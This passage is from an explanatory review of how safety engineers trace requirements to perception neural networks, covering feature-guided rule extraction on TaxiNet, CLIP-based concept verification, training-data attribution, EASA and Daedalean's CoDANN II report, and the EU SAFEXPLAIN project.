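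The objection about confidence is correct, but a conventional trace doesn't prove that code is correct either. It does lead an assessor to a function they can read, whereas Aravantinos and Diehl's traces lead to photographs and a list of past decisions. An assessor can use these to find missing data or an unjustified change, but not a learned behaviour that nobody asked for, because none of the traces lead to anything the network has learned.

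Aravantinos and Diehl argue that engineers can apply the scheme now and that it is easier to use than explainable AI. They also thought explanation research might later provide better things to trace, and other researchers have since tried to find them inside the network.

### Rules over neurons

*Feature-guided analysis* looks for neurons whose activity reveals whether an image has a feature that people care about, such as a visible centre line on a runway. Engineers label some images according to whether the feature is present, run the network on them and record the activations in one or more layers. Software then fits a decision tree that predicts the label from the activations. Each path through the tree gives a rule. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026) shows one for a network that reads handwritten digits:

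if N₁,₃₁ ≤ 4.32 and N₁,₄₅ ≤ 1.94, the image shows a 1

N₁,₃₁ is the activation of neuron 31 in layer 1. The method keeps only rules that were right for every labelled image they covered. For example, if 66 images with the feature and 3 without it end up at the same point in the tree, the software discards the rule for that point.

A rule of this kind could connect a requirement to neurons. Suppose the requirement is to brake whenever a pedestrian is in the road. "Pedestrian" is hard to define in terms of pixels, but engineers could replace the word with the neuron rule. A verifier could then check whether the remaining layers output a braking command for all activations that satisfy the rule. An earlier proposal, *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), addressed the same difficulty by training an extra component on the late layers to recognise the condition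 named in a specification.

The inventors of feature-guided analysis tried it on TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from a wing-mounted camera, and on a network that detects objects in street scenes. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with other networks and compared the results. A rule's precision is the share of images satisfying it that have the feature. Its recall is the share of images with the feature that satisfy it. The table gives both for a selection of rules, measured on test images.

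| Network | Feature | Conditions in the rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Centre line present | 4 | 93% | 100% |
| TaxiNet | Centre line absent | 2 | 100% | 12% |
| TaxiNet | Aircraft on the centre line | 6 | 13.5% | 45.5% |
| Street scenes | Vehicle present | 20 | 91% | 59% |
| Street scenes | Pedestrian present | 25 | 70% | 35% |
| Digits | The digit 1 | 15 | 99.9% | 90.2% |
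| Digits | A digit with a circle (0, 6, 8 or 9) | 52 | 99.0% | 30.2% |

If 1,000 street images show a pedestrian, the pedestrian rule would cover about 350 of them, along with 150 images that show none. A proof that the network reacts correctly whenever the rule holds would therefore not cover most of the images with pedestrians. The table includes only one rule per feature, so engineers could combine several rules to cover more.

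The inventors also suggest using the rules to keep TaxiNet within its operating conditions, which should include a visible centre line. A monitor that rejected images satisfying the "absent" rule would have missed 88% of the test images without a centre line. Accepting only images that satisfied the "present" rule would have worked much better, since the monitor would have accepted every image with a centre line and only 7% of the accepted images would have lacked one.

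The researchers used heatmaps to check their rules for TaxiNet. For "centre line present", the pixels that most affected the neurons in the rule lay on the centre line. This is a sensible use of an explanation because it can cast doubt on a proposed trace, but the researchers judged the heatmaps by eye rather than scoring them. They had already found a problem without rules or heatmaps when they labelled the images, because all 450 showed cloudy daytime conditions.

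In the replication, average precision rose above 99% for both digits and microscope images of lymphoma, a type of cancer, compared with about 77% for TaxiNet and 74% for street scenes. Formica and colleagues think this may encourage engineers of safety-critical systems to use the method. The comparison is probably too favourable. The replication's features were the classes the networks had learned to output, or combinations of them, while the inventors of the method had looked for shadows and skid marks on the runway, which TaxiNet doesn't output. The labels for the small patches of lymphoma images also came from a network's own confident predictions.

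Recall depends strongly on the network and its training. Across three digit networks, average recall ranged from 60% to 82%. When Formica's team retrained a lymphoma network on different portions of the data, average recall ranged from 67% to 90%. They also had to retrain a digit network to suit another version of its software, and recall for "circle" rose from 50% to 71%. A developer would have to extract and check the rules again after every retraining, even if the architecture and requirements hadn't changed.

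The original experiments can't be repeated exactly because TaxiNet belongs to Boeing, the method's inventors didn't share the retrained street-scene network, and their code isn't public. Formica's team wrote and published its own version of the method.

The average digit rule has 23 conditions, which Formica and colleagues consider compact enough for engineers to interpret. An engineer can read 23 thresholds, but the neurons aren't labelled, so the rule doesn't show why those thresholds indicate a circle. It also doesn't establish that the network uses the circle to reach its answer.

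### From a feature to the actual requirement

Even a perfect rule for the centre line would differ from Boeing's requirement. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), the main requirement was that TaxiNet should keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centre line. Whether it does so depends on a sequence of images and on how the aircraft responds to each estimate. A team at Berkeley tested this directly with 30-second taxiing simulations that varied conditions such as the aircraft's starting position, so the tests trace to the requirement without referring to individual neurons.

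*rbt4dnn* (2025) generalises this idea for single images. An image generator produces pictures that match the condition in a written requirement, and the rest of the requirement determines which output is correct. The experiments covered digits, faces, everyday photographs and driving scenes, and the generated tests revealed faults. An assessor can trace the requirement to each test and see whether the network passed. The tests can't reveal learned behaviour that no requirement mentions, and their quality is limited by the generator, which might produce unrealistic pedestrians.

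*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) also linked neurons to failures. It ran TaxiNet on 5,554 images and looked for rules that predict when the network's estimate breaks the correctness condition. One rule covered 755 images, and the network was wrong on all of them. The software had selected rules with no exceptions among those images, so this perfect record is less impressive than it seems. Software can apply such a rule during taxiing and raise an alarm. An engineer could then trace the requirement to the alarm and the alarm to particular neurons, and test on new images how often the alarm is right.

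### Specifications written in concepts

Labelling images for every feature is slow. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) avoided much of this work in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* by using CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns an image or a piece of text into a list of 512 numbers, and the two lists are similar if the text fits the image. An engineer can therefore measure how strongly an image shows "wheels" by comparing its list with those for phrases about wheels.

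Mangal and colleagues wanted to check another network, which sorts photographs into ten classes such as trucks and cats. They proceeded in four steps:

- They wrote statements such as "if the answer is truck, then wheels are more strongly present than ears".
- They fitted a linear formula that translates the activations in the network's second-to-last layer into CLIP's numbers.
- They tested on ordinary images how often each statement held after this translation.
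- They used a solver to search for activations that would break the statement.

The statements came from existing labels. For each class, a concept counted as relevant if it appeared in more than 70% of the training images. Each statement paired a relevant concept with an irrelevant one, so trucks, with 6 relevant and 12 irrelevant concepts, had 72 statements. The ten classes had 522 in total. On test images of trucks, the statements held at consistently high rates, except those involving "text".

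The solver needed at most a few seconds per statement, because the final part of the network is a single linear layer and the norms that would complicate the comparison cancel out. For each statement, it found the largest possible violation, ε:

ε = largest value of (strength of ears − strength of wheels), over all allowed activations for which the answer is truck

If ε is positive, the statement can fail. The result depends on which activations are allowed. Mangal and colleagues took the images that the network had classified as trucks, recorded the smallest and largest activation of each neuron, and allowed each neuron any value between the two.

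The allowed region can include combinations of neuron values that no real image produces. Suppose there are only two neurons, one measuring wheels and the other ears. One image gives them the values 1 and 0, and another gives them 4 and 3. Wheels are stronger in both images, but the allowed region runs from 1 to 4 for wheels and from 0 to 3 for ears, so it also contains the point with wheels at 1 and ears at 3. If the network outputs "truck" there, the solver reports a violation that may never occur in practice.

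Violations were smaller in smaller regions. Mangal's team divided the truck images into 11 groups with similar activation patterns. Every statement held in two of the groups, but each of those regions contained only a single point. The team concludes that proofs are possible for very large models but the properties hold only in small regions. A certifier would need a region that covers the specified operating conditions, but nobody knows how to describe all realistic images mathematically.

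The translation between the networks is another weak point. It accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's numbers on test images. CLIP recognised the plane in one photograph, but the translated activations indicated a ship. The network being examined had also answered "ship", so the translation reproduced its mistake, as an engineer studying the network would want. In other cases, a violation could come from the translation or from CLIP, and the proof doesn't distinguish these from a fault in the network. CLIP would also become part of the safety evidence, and it would probably need qualification too under EASA's approach.

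Despite these weaknesses, the violation score takes a written statement as input and changes when the network doesn't satisfy it, which no heatmap score does. The statements aren't safety requirements, though. A comparison of wheels and ears checks whether the network has plausible reasons for answering "truck", but a car company would need a statement about missed pedestrians or braking. Nothing in the set of 522 statements indicates whether a concept is missing.

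Hu, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, developed the idea into a tool for finding faults. They use CLIP to build heatmaps of concepts, then compare a new image's heatmap with stored heatmaps from correct and incorrect answers. If it resembles those from incorrect answers, the software can reject the output. Because the explanation is used to detect errors, engineers can evaluate it by counting the errors it catches, without first deciding whether the heatmap is faithful.

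### Tracing an output to training examples

A domain coverage model links a requirement to training images but stops short of the network's behaviour. Training-data attribution could continue the link, because it estimates how much each training example affected an output. The most direct definition is:

influence of an example = output after training on all examples − output after training without that example

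One simple model has a single weight w and predicts y as w × x. Training by least squares sets w to Σxy ÷ Σx². With the examples (1, 2), (2, 4) and (1, 5), the weight is 15/6 = 2.5, so the prediction for x = 2 is 5. Without the third example, the weight is 10/5 = 2 and the prediction is 4, so the third example has an influence of 1 on this prediction. It doesn't fit the pattern of the other two, so an engineer might check whether its label is wrong.

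Retraining a large network once for every training example would take far too long, so practical methods estimate each example's influence, usually from gradients. These estimates are also explanations, and their accuracy needs to be checked.

Suppose a car misses a pedestrian at a roundabout, and the most influential training images all show one-way streets. The domain coverage model would show which part of the requirement those images were meant to cover, and the engineers would have a reason to collect more images of roundabouts. But almost every training image may have some influence. If 50,000 images each contribute a little, someone must choose a cut-off, and an assessor would learn very little from a link to thousands of images.

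Aravantinos and Diehl considered a related idea, in which the training software links each weight to the examples that influenced it most. They rejected it because a reviewer could look at the weight and the images and still not understand the connection. Tracing outputs to training examples avoids part of this problem, since people can understand both a missed pedestrian and a photograph, but it doesn't solve the problem of unknown faults. In the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, lists of influential training examples were as ineffective as heatmaps at revealing a shortcut that nobody was looking for.

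### Daedalean's traffic detector

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of explanation methods in an aviation project. It reports on joint work by EASA and Daedalean, and its example is a camera system that detects other aircraft, either to advise a pilot or to control an autonomous aircraft.

They argue that a network already has a system-level explanation, made up of the data, the controlled training process and the statistical argument that performance will carry over to new images. A specialist can follow this explanation without understanding the weights. Explanation methods can also help to check that the data match the conditions of use and help people understand individual outputs.

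One case from the project shows why the first role is useful. A detector trained on pictures of R66 helicopters mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. The rotor of an R66 sits on a roughly triangular part that resembles a cone, so the network may have learned to rely on that shape. To investigate this, engineers could generate images that strongly activate the "helicopter" output, then add pictures of cones to the training data. They wouldn't need to score the explanation, because they could count how often the retrained network still mistakes cones for helicopters.

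Cima and colleagues warn that engineers who apply explanation methods blindly may gain false confidence. They suggest four conditions that a project could impose on heatmaps:

- They should change when the network is untrained.
- They should change when the link between images and labels is random.
- They should make no use of the correct answer.
- They should behave sensibly on known data, for example by being strongest around the objects and weak elsewhere.

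The first two conditions are randomisation tests. The last is close to a localisation score and has the same drawback. If a network relies on the clouds behind an aircraft, a heatmap that shows this faithfully fails the condition.

Missed aircraft are a bigger concern than false alarms. The project's hazard analysis considers an unannounced loss of traffic alerts while another aircraft is on a collision course. It rates this as hazardous for the advisory system and catastrophic for the autonomous one. Most explanation methods start from a detection, and explaining why the network found nothing is harder. The report suggests showing where the network's confidence was highest, even if it stayed below the detection threshold. For a correct detection, pilots would get an enlarged picture of the aircraft, which is much simpler than a heatmap.

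The report also uses "traceability" more narrowly to mean the link between the trained model and the version that runs on the aircraft. Engineers often compress a network to make it faster, and this can change its outputs. Cima and colleagues recommend comparing the two versions and verifying important properties again on the final hardware. This link ensures that evidence about one version applies to the other, but it doesn't connect either version to a requirement about detecting aircraft.

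### SAFEXPLAIN's cars, trains and spacecraft

SAFEXPLAIN was an EU-funded project that ended in September 2025. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, it aimed for deep learning that can explain why it satisfies safety requirements, "with end-to-end traceability". The Barcelona Supercomputing Center and five partners worked on three cases, one each for cars, railways and space. AIKO, the company that led the space case, says the project added development steps for AI to the traditional safety lifecycle and tested its guidelines and software on all three cases.

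Much of the resulting technology adds safeguards around the network. DLLib, a software library that SAFEXPLAIN (2025) released in October, combines the answers of several models, estimates their uncertainty and looks for unusual inputs, activations and outputs. Its description groups explainability with supervision, meaning lightweight checks that reveal possible problems while the model runs. BSC's *Safexplain* describes another component that runs AI models redundantly and with deliberate differences, to make a single wrong prediction less likely to cause a failure.

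insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) describes a demonstration in which the AI influences decisions but doesn't determine them alone. This makes traceability easier. An engineer can write a conventional requirement for the supervising software, such as "if the two models disagree about an obstacle, slow down", and trace it to ordinary code. The requirement to recognise the obstacle still ends at the networks. The safeguards also fail if all the models make the same mistake with high confidence, which could happen if they learned it from the same data.

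*Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025), from the project partner exida Development, is closer to a domain coverage model. It lists situations in which an automotive, railway or aerospace system has to work and describes how the intended function should behave in each. An engineer could trace test data to these situations and find those without tests. Like the domain coverage model, the catalogue can reveal a missing test but not what the network has learned.
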